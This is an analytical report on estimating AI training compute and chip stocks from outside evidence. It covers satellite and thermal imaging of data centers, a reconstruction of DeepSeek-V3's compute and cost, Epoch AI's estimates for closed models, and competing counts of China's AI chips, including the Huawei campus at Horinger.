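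Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus, based largely on its cooling equipment, range from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the roughly 300 MW suggested by the substations. But substations show only what the grid can deliver. An analyst who counted them in the spring of 2025 and overlooked the turbines would have missed most of the generating capacity available to the site.

### Telling whether a site is running

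A finished building may stand idle for months while its owner waits for chips or power. Ordinary satellite images are much better at dating construction than at showing whether a site has started operating. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this is because little changes on the outside once a data center is complete, and recent images are harder to get than old ones.

Parked cars, which Epoch AI noted at Abilene, are weak evidence that a data center is operating. The Federation of American Scientists points out that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site. Technicians still installing servers park there too. Construction equipment is also weak evidence that a site is idle. In October 2025, more than a year after Colossus began operating, an unpaved lot beside it still held what looked like containers and stored equipment.

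Moving fans would be stronger evidence, and a video from the ground or a drone could show them, though operators also run fans during tests. Vapor can help at sites with cooling towers, which may give off a visible plume in cold or damp air but can run at full load without one in hot, dry air. Air-cooled chillers like those at Abilene never give off vapor, so its absence there doesn't show whether they are running.

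Heat is more direct evidence that turbines are running than an ordinary photograph, which shows them whether or not they are on. After the photographs of the 35 turbines came out in April 2025, Memphis Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center then sent up another plane with a thermal camera. Its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat. The mayor's claim was specific enough to test, and his number was far too low on the day of the flight.

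Journalists later used the same method at Southaven. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* dates its thermal drone footage of running turbines to late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA restated that such turbines need a permit in advance.

Turbines are easy to detect by their heat, though, because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, and both cameras were close to them. The air leaving a data center's chillers is only moderately warmer than the surrounding air, and a satellite has to detect the difference from hundreds of kilometers away. Detecting turbines therefore doesn't show that a satellite can tell a half-full data hall from a full one.

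SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says its images can show which parts of a site are active. Its main public example, from an article (SatVu, 2025), is a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin mining center in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the image distinguishes active from dormant equipment, including rooftop chillers and transformers. The article calls the image "near-real-time" but does not give its date. SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, three months after the article, so the image must come from an earlier source.

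SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) goes further, telling investors that heat will often reveal a site's start days or weeks before any public announcement, but it names no site where this has happened. It also describes the monitoring as continuous and unaffected by weather, which is doubtful because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

Neither article compares the heat in an image with a site's metered electricity use, and no independent test of SatVu's claims appears to have been published. In a fair test, SatVu would photograph a set of data centers whose hourly power use someone else knows, including some that are idle or partly full, and its analysts would estimate the load before seeing the meter readings. SynMax's thermal survey of Microsoft's Wisconsin site used an aircraft, so it does not test satellite imaging.

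Even a method that passed such a test would measure only electricity use, so it could not tell bitcoin mining from AI.

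## Reconstructing one training run: DeepSeek-V3

A camera can show where a training run might have taken place but not how large it was, so outsiders work mostly from what the developer publishes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, published more than most developers. When it released its model V3 in December 2024, it reported the model's size, the amount of training text, the number and type of chips, and the hours they ran. It put the cost at $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and some commentators began to suspect that DeepSeek had understated the cost.

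### Two formulas, one run

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two standard ways to calculate the size of a run. One starts from the model:

Training compute = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights. For each token, the model multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two FLOP per weight. Training also needs a backward pass to calculate how to adjust the weights. This takes about twice as many operations, or four FLOP per weight, bringing the total to about six.

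V3 does not use all its weights for every token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights belong to separate blocks called experts. In most layers, each token passes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

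An analyst who put in all 671 billion would get a result 18 times too high.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × time × rated speed × utilization

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from most of its text. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same speed at AI arithmetic. That speed is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, half the 8-bit rating. H800s running at the full 16-bit speed for 2.664 million chip-hours could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the implied utilization is about 35%. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%.

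DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and at the 8-bit rating the utilization is only 17%. Epoch AI got 23% in January 2025 because it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek later said it used. The number of operations is the same in all three cases. The choice of rating matters more when an analyst knows the chip-hours but not the model, and has to guess the utilization. A guess of 30–50% at the 16-bit rating gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the right answer. The same guess at the 8-bit rating gives 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that is entirely too high. Epoch AI prefers the model formula when it has the details it needs, because the formula doesn't require a guess about utilization.

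DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives more detail. V3 processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the original report. The paper reports utilization of 38.9% or 43.7%, depending on the counting method. Both figures are above 35% because they include attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text, which the factor of six leaves out. The 43.7% figure counts comparisons with every other token, while the 38.9% figure counts only those with earlier tokens, about half as many. Without any of these comparisons, the rate is 338 trillion operations per second per chip, close to the 342 trillion from the simple formula. Using the 38.9% figure, V3's pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the simple formula is about a tenth too low.

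### What the agreement proves

Outsiders can check the model's size because DeepSeek released the weights, but they cannot count the training tokens or GPU-hours. Epoch AI multiplied out the dimensions in V3's configuration file and got 653 billion parameters for all the selectable experts (256 per layer), which is consistent with a model total of 671 billion.

The comparison would expose a large understatement. The run needs about 920,000 chip-hours even if the chips run at their full 16-bit rating, and 1.85 million at 50% utilization, so a claim of 500,000 from DeepSeek would have been hard to believe.

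The utilization check would miss an understatement that kept the figures consistent. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.3 million GPU-hours and halved both numbers in its report, the implied utilization would still be 35%. The check therefore shows only that the published figures fit together, as carefully invented ones would. DeepSeek may also have had a motive to understate its compute. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns readers to consider how much the story behind the compute numbers matters to the company.

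Still, the figures are less surprising than the headlines suggested. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on a similar amount of text, according to Willison, or 11 times as many as V3. It also uses 11 times as many parameters per token, 405 billion to V3's 37 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama implies 35% utilization at the 16-bit rating, the same as V3's, so DeepSeek did not need to use its chips unusually efficiently. V3's quality still needs explaining, given how few parameters it uses per token, and Epoch AI attributes it to better design and perhaps better data.

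Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought that, if anything, the run used a lot of chip time for such a model. It attributed this to traffic between chips. V3's experts are on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another. Epoch AI calculated that one such exchange per layer would take more than 11 days in total over the run if all the data went over the slower network between servers, and each layer needs several. DeepSeek reduced the delay by sending each token to at most four servers and by continuing to compute while the data traveled.

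### $5.6 million and 50,000 chips

The $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers pretraining and 124,000 chip-hours of later training. It leaves out salaries, data, experiments and the purchase of the chips.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It puts the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. It likens calling $6 million the cost of V3 to giving the price of one part as the price of the whole product.

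Both numbers can be right, because one describes the whole fleet and the other describes a single training run. Ten thousand H800s provide about 88 million chip-hours in a year, and training V3 took 3% of that. The fleet also had less computing power than 50,000 H100s, as Patel and colleagues stressed. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s, which count as 0.15 H100e each, the total was about 24,500 H100e. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading.

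The fleet estimate is harder to check than the training run. SemiAnalysis refers readers to a paid product for the detailed analysis, and DeepSeek has not published a total. DeepSeek did say that the network it built for V3 could connect 16,384 chips, but that it installed just over 2,000 because of policy and regulatory constraints. Since this describes only one cluster, it neither confirms nor contradicts an estimate of 50,000 chips spread across several locations.

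DeepSeek also used chips before the run started. Its researchers test each new technique on small models, tune it briefly at large scale and only then include it in the final run. They first tried 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The 2.788 million GPU hours don't include any of this work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in V3 and Llama 3, and finds that the compute needed to develop the more demanding ones doubles every year.

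Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to estimate how much research compute goes on such work. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and, Epoch AI estimates, 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. These are shares of money rather than FLOP, and experiments may use chips less efficiently than final runs. If V3's share was in the same range, the research program behind it used $25 million to $58 million of compute. This range is rough because the percentages cover all of a company's final runs, but it is several times the headline cost and far below $1.6 billion.

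### V4 and the leaked remarks

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions, and a transcript leaked. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) tested the transcript's technical claims. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. If he meant B200s, that is about 10,000 H100 equivalents.

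Cunningham considers four to one a reasonable ratio for inference, but estimates that for training large models, one Nvidia GB300 matches eight to ten of the Huawei chips. The 16,000 would then be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. The remark concerns only Huawei chips, so it does not test SemiAnalysis's estimate of the Nvidia chips DeepSeek had 18 months earlier.

The leak also doesn't show where DeepSeek trained V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training, but that could mean pretraining or the later stages, called post-training. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training. The evidence doesn't establish that DeepSeek used them for pretraining, and it still appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

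The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. LongCat 2.0, a model of the same total size from the Chinese company Meituan, uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token. If V4-Pro uses about as many, its pretraining took roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times V3's total.

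The hardware formula is less useful for these newer models. The Huawei-led team in the headline used at least 1,000 chips but gave no running time or utilization, so nobody can calculate how much computation it did. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's base case assumes 30% utilization, which Huawei had reported for a different model, and gives a run of about 33 days. Meituan has not published the duration, so outsiders can't yet test that prediction. For Kimi K3, the Chinese developer Moonshot has not published even the number of training tokens. Cunningham assumed the same number as LongCat, 35 trillion, and got about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens, the estimate is half what it should be.

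### Models whose makers publish neither size nor data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose neither parameters nor tokens, so Epoch AI uses whatever other evidence it can find. These are some of the estimates in a list that Epoch AI compiled in 2025 of models above 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence | Epoch AI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and duration | Low-precision |
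| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Anthropic's comments on cost | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, duration and xAI's statements | High-precision |
| o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Likely base model and company resources | Speculative |

For GPT-4, Epoch AI applied the hardware formula to secondhand reports. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's 16-bit rating of 312 trillion operations per second, Epoch AI's estimate implies a utilization of 31–35%, so this run passes the same test as V3. But the inputs are much less reliable, because OpenAI has not confirmed them.

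Epoch AI's documentation translates its grades into 90% intervals. A "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 either way, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, although the list grades it "likely". A factor of 31 either side of GPT-4's estimate would range from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes both V3 and Grok 4.

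When it has no hardware details, Epoch AI can estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It takes models of known training compute, fits a curve for each benchmark that relates score to compute, and uses the curve to find the compute that matches the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the largest errors was for V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method overestimates the compute of efficient models because they score higher than is typical for the compute they used.

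A less efficient model would produce the opposite error, and GPT-4.5 may be an example. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining and suggests that the real cost was somewhat below the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. At Grok 4's ratio of cost to compute, $200 million buys about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the figure in the table.

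Epoch AI does not use the benchmark method for reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their scores depend partly on the compute used to do so. It still thinks these models are above 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the models they were probably developed from and the chips their makers had, but it does not estimate how far above. Besides the 33 models on its list, Epoch AI named 22 that it believed were below 10²⁵ FLOP but could not confidently rule out.

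Epoch AI compared the compute used in GPT-5's final training run with that of GPT-4.5's, without estimating a figure for GPT-5. It argued that GPT-5's run very likely used less, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. The total compute behind GPT-5 was probably still larger, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Tracking only final runs would therefore have suggested a slowdown despite this increase in spending.

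In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that compute for frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the record would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Growth may have slowed, but it seems more likely that developers have stopped releasing the details needed to estimate compute. Fleet sizes no longer narrow the possibilities much either. Epoch AI's Josh You told the publication Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

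### What counts as training

Even with full disclosure, analysts would have to decide which computation to include. Multiplying parameters by tokens works for pretraining because the model is trained on a known quantity of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers, which is the same kind of computation used to respond to customers.

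Epoch AI's estimate for R1 shows how far off an outside estimate of this stage can be. In January 2025 it estimated that the main phase of R1's reinforcement learning used about 2.1 trillion tokens, based on 8,000 steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. It assumed 8 FLOP per parameter per token, because attention takes more compute for long answers, and got a total of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. It put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million. DeepSeek had not published the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI took both from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that they were the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate.

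DeepSeek later released its own figures, which a summary titled *DeepSeek R1* lists as 101,000 H800-hours for that phase and 147,000 in all, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Even at their full 16-bit rating, H800s could perform only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 GPU-hours, so DeepSeek's figure and Epoch AI's estimate can hardly both be right. The estimate is more likely to be wrong, because its inputs were borrowed. The reported total is also only about 5% of what V3 took, which weakens the suggestion by Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek left compute out of its first R1 paper because the figure would have revealed a larger fleet.

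R1 has gone through peer review, but peer reviewers do not normally audit a company's computing logs, so R1's reported hours, like V3's, still rest on DeepSeek's word. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* treats the company as apparently vindicated on the strength of that review.

For R1, this stage was small. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, so leaving out the later stages made little difference. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. An analyst who counts only pretraining tokens will miss a growing share of the total.

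Distillation, or training one model on another's output, raises a different problem. DeepSeek used R1-series models to teach V3 to reason during post-training, and it built R1 on V3's pretrained base. It also used about 800,000 samples to teach smaller models to reason, at very little cost. Patel and colleagues believe that some of DeepSeek's own data came from OpenAI's models. If so, part of the computation behind V3 or R1 took place on OpenAI's chips.

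Epoch AI counts the pretraining of any base model that a developer builds on, and records fine-tuning separately. Under this rule, the compute of a teacher model that only supplied text is not counted, because the teacher is not part of the new model. Epoch AI asks whether that is right when a large model writes the training data for a smaller one. For example, if GPT-4.5 had written much of GPT-5's training text, including the teacher's compute would give GPT-5 a larger total than GPT-4.5.

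## Adding up one country's chips: China

Published totals for China's AI chips at the end of 2025 range from about 1.2 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Most of that gap comes from decisions about what to include. The main counts all use the same evidence, the accounts of the companies that sell the chips.

### From revenue to a world total

To estimate Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI starts with the company's data center revenue from computing, excluding networking. That revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 and $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI uses executives' remarks to investors to split the revenue among chip types, divides each part by an estimated price to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100e. The split needs care because chips differ so much in speed. For example, counting 100,000 H20s as H100s would overstate the total by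 85,000 H100e.

Google designs its own TPU chips and until recently kept them for itself, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom. Epoch AI also estimates sales for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smaller makers, including every Chinese maker except Huawei, and does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

The total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e. A typical Epoch AI interval, a factor of 1.5 either way, would put the true figure between 13 and 30 million, though errors for different makers should partly cancel. For TPUs alone, the central estimate is almost 4 million, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it reached roughly 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026.

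### ChinaTalk's four lines

In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had obtained by any route. His result, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, has four parts:

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
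| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The mix of legally imported chips changed as American export controls tightened. Until October 2022 Chinese companies could buy the A100, and they bought about 198,000 of them, or 62,000 H100e. Nvidia then sold them about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, both made for China, before Washington restricted those as well. The H20 followed, and by April 2025 China had bought about 1.5 million of them. H20s made up three quarters of the legally imported chips but slightly less than half of the total H100e from legal imports.

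AMD's chips add only about 22,000 H100e, and that may be an overestimate. ChinaTalk describes AMD's MI308X as equivalent to the H20 but counts each one as 0.66 H100e, more than four times the H20's rating. Giving the MI308X the H20's rating would remove about 17,000 H100e, which would barely change the total.

Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) from Chinese-made chips, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Nine other makers account for the rest, and their chips are much weaker. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, which come to only 70,500 H100e. The figures for several of the smaller makers only run to mid-2025. ChinaTalk considers the unit counts more reliable than the speeds, because no outsider has shown how close Chinese chips come to their rated performance.

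For smuggled chips, ChinaTalk took a CNAS estimate for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025.

The interval for the total is wider than the method requires. ChinaTalk seems to have added the four lower ends to get 1.75 million and the four upper ends to get 4.8 million, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the same inputs give a 90% interval of roughly 2.3 to 4 million. The wider range may still be safer, since the intervals for smuggled and rented chips rest largely on judgment.

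### The chips China rents

A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia or Virginia over a network without importing them. This remote use is the largest of ChinaTalk's four line items and the least certain. Zakaria listed known projects, chiefly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. He gave each project a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation that included a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. He also asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

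*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. It says the true figure is probably near the lower bound if press reports are accurate.

In April, ChinaTalk put rented chips at more than a third of its total. Its new model, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* from November 2026, puts them at about a fifth, with roughly 1.2 million H100e in rented clusters large enough for frontier training. The number of rented chips could still have risen, because the total has grown. But the new figures also cast doubt on the April estimate of rented chips. By ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch AI's site data, data centers in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. Subtracting that from 1.2 million leaves about 500,000 for the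 start of the year, which is half the April estimate and below the bottom of its interval. The comparison is loose, because the 1.2 million leaves out small clusters and the April figure may have included sites that opened early in 2026 or had yet to open.

ChinaTalk has also revised its view of how the rented chips can be used. In April it thought that delays over long distances would probably rule out large-scale training on them. A reader replied that distance was not a major obstacle to training and that Chinese limits on exporting user data were more likely to be one. By November ChinaTalk counted rented clusters as a third of the compute that Chinese labs could use to train their most advanced models.

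American regulators may soon know more than outsiders do. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a license to supply chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule treats a data center operator that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator.

### Counting from the other end

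The day after Zakaria's count appeared, his colleague Nick Corvino published one based on the work the chips do. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, he estimated that serving all of China's AI users would take 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He attributes about 50,000 of these to business customers, a figure he scaled down from OpenAI's disclosures about its own business customers. He attributes another 30,000 to recommendation systems such as the one behind Douyin, and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure he is least confident in. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.

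For training he began with the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised them by half, on the suspicion that Chinese labs understate their compute. After allowing for the number of labs, their failed runs and their experiments, he reached 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that a training chip works four months a year at 80% utilization, or 2,336 hours, so the country needs about 128,000 of them. The rest is division:

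Chips installed for inference = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

Minimum installed stock = 431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 (before rounding)

Total stock = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 55% allows for hours of low demand and spare capacity in working data centers. The 20% is meant to cover the whole fleet, including chips in transit, in storage or waiting between training runs.

The match between the two counts is weak evidence, even though Zakaria and Corvino say they did not compare numbers until both had finished and there is no reason to doubt it. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Any value between about 12% and 31% would have put the total inside Zakaria's interval, so the two counts were almost bound to be compatible, and their agreement to within 100,000 is luck.

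The last step also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 he divides by it already includes an allowance for idle chips. On average over the year, 237,000 chips are busy with inference and about 34,000 with training. Dividing the total by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published answer. Getting 2.8 million requires the 20% to mean that four out of five Chinese chips are not yet in regular service at all, a much stronger claim.

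Official figures on AI use raise the opposite problem. A page of the Fujian Provincial Government (2026) quotes the head of China's National Data Administration as saying that the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026. Corvino's estimate for business use assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article pointed out that, at that rate, the official total would require 7.3 million H100e, about 30 times the number Corvino estimates are serving users. The official total may include text that models read as well as text they write, and reading takes much less time per token. Small models also need less computation than large ones. Until someone establishes how many tokens an H100e handles in an hour, the token total cannot be used to confirm either count.

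Corvino and Zakaria also both assume that Chinese companies are hiding compute. Corvino added an allowance for unreported training, and Zakaria added one for undiscovered rentals. If Chinese companies hide less than ChinaTalk believes, both totals are too high. For V3, at least, Epoch AI found no sign of underreporting.

### Owned, used or located in China

Epoch AI's figure for China is less than half of ChinaTalk's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies did. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, citing the New York Times, gives the corresponding amount as about 1.16 million H100e.

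The two counts do not actually disagree about the chips they have in common. ChinaTalk's legal imports and its Huawei chips also add up to 1.16 million, because ChinaTalk took those figures from Epoch AI. The rest of the gap is a matter of definition:

| What the count includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Also other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
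| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance counts as Oracle's. The rented chips that ChinaTalk counts therefore overlap with Epoch AI's totals for American companies.

Epoch AI has since made its own estimate of smuggled chips, which readers can switch on in its chart. The median in its report is 660,000 H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 452,000. With smuggled chips included, Epoch AI's total for China is also 1.82 million, even without the nine smaller Chinese makers.

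A third possibility is to count by location. Epoch AI's import database does this using customs records and data on domestic production. Based on that database, *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This method counts the Johor cluster as Malaysian. Location is the better guide to how much compute China would keep if foreign owners stopped renting to it, while a count by use, including rentals, is more informative about what its labs can train today.

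CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips rather than H100e, projecting 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China, a ratio of about three to one. The legal imports and Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's data total 4.4 million units, close to CSIS's figure for China. But they amount to only 1.37 million H100e, because most of them are H20s or Chinese chips with a fraction of an H100's speed.

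The think tank IFP's estimate for October 2026 is coincidentally also 4.6 million, but in H100e. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the estimate includes legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and about 1 million H100e of foreign cloud compute. ChinaTalk's November figures imply a higher total of around 6 million H100e, if 1.2 million is about a fifth of China's compute.

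### The official Chinese figure

China's National Data Administration publishes a total of its own. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), on the site of a state trade-promotion body, gives it as 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is 1,590 exaFLOPS, and one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The page does not mention whether these are 8-bit or 16-bit operations, so there are two possible conversions:

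If 8-bit: 1,590 exaFLOPS ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 0.8 million H100e

If 16-bit: 1,590 exaFLOPS ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 1.6 million H100e

*报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, a report by Gao (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, supplies the missing detail by marking the figure "FP16", or 16-bit. The figure therefore converts to 1.6 million H100e, between the 1.37 million for legally imported and Chinese-made chips and the 1.82 million that includes smuggled ones. An analyst who assumed 8-bit would have got a total below Epoch AI's count of legal imports and Huawei chips alone, and might have concluded that outsiders were exaggerating.

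This modestly supports the outside estimates of chips inside China, but it has no bearing on rentals abroad. It is also unclear how the government arrived at the number, or whether it includes smuggled chips. According to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025), the national monitoring system could observe 857,000 petaFLOPS at the end of December 2025, a little over half of the official total. The rest presumably comes from reports by operators and local governments.

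Comparing official figures across years is riskier still, because the unit probably changed. The Fujian Provincial Government (2025), citing the industry ministry, reported 90 exaFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of 2024. The figure a year later was 1,590, about 18 times as high, but the older series was probably in 32-bit operations, which chips perform much more slowly than lower-precision ones. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives 32-bit as the unit of the government's 2025 target of 300 exaFLOPS for all computing. Gu reports a separate 2024 figure from the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur of 725 exaFLOPS, eight times the official one.

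Even the newer figures show uneven growth. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* reports 2,592 exaFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year before. That implies about 1,050 exaFLOPS in September 2025, so the total would have risen by half in the last three months of that year. In the next three months it rose by only 18%, to the 1,882 exaFLOPS reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). China may have installed an unusual number of chips in late 2025, but a change in what the agencies count could also explain the jump.

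The March figure was also misread. Chen's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* relays a South China Morning Post report that the figure was more than 6,000 times the Chinese capacity on the Top500 list of supercomputers, and that some experts suspected a hidden pool of computing power. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, gave two more ordinary reasons for the gap. China has stopped submitting its best machines to the list, and AI performance figures are usually higher than those for general computing.

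### Huawei's campus at Horinger

National totals cannot show how many Chinese-made chips are at any one site, but the satellite method used at Abilene can give a rough idea. Epoch AI has applied it to a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that the campus had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e in August 2026.

Builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Two of them later got the heavy cooling typical of AI work, and Epoch AI leaves out the third. Its evidence for when each building began operating includes a June 2025 image in which some of the cooling fans on Building 1 have colored smears. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. A still image can therefore show that a fan is moving, but not how hard the computers below are working.

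In March 2026 there was water vapor above Building 1. Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May 12 Building 4 had moving fans and cars parked in front. Building 5 was nearly complete then and had moving fans on August 18. Epoch AI uses the date of the image as the opening date, so Building 5 may have started up to three months earlier.

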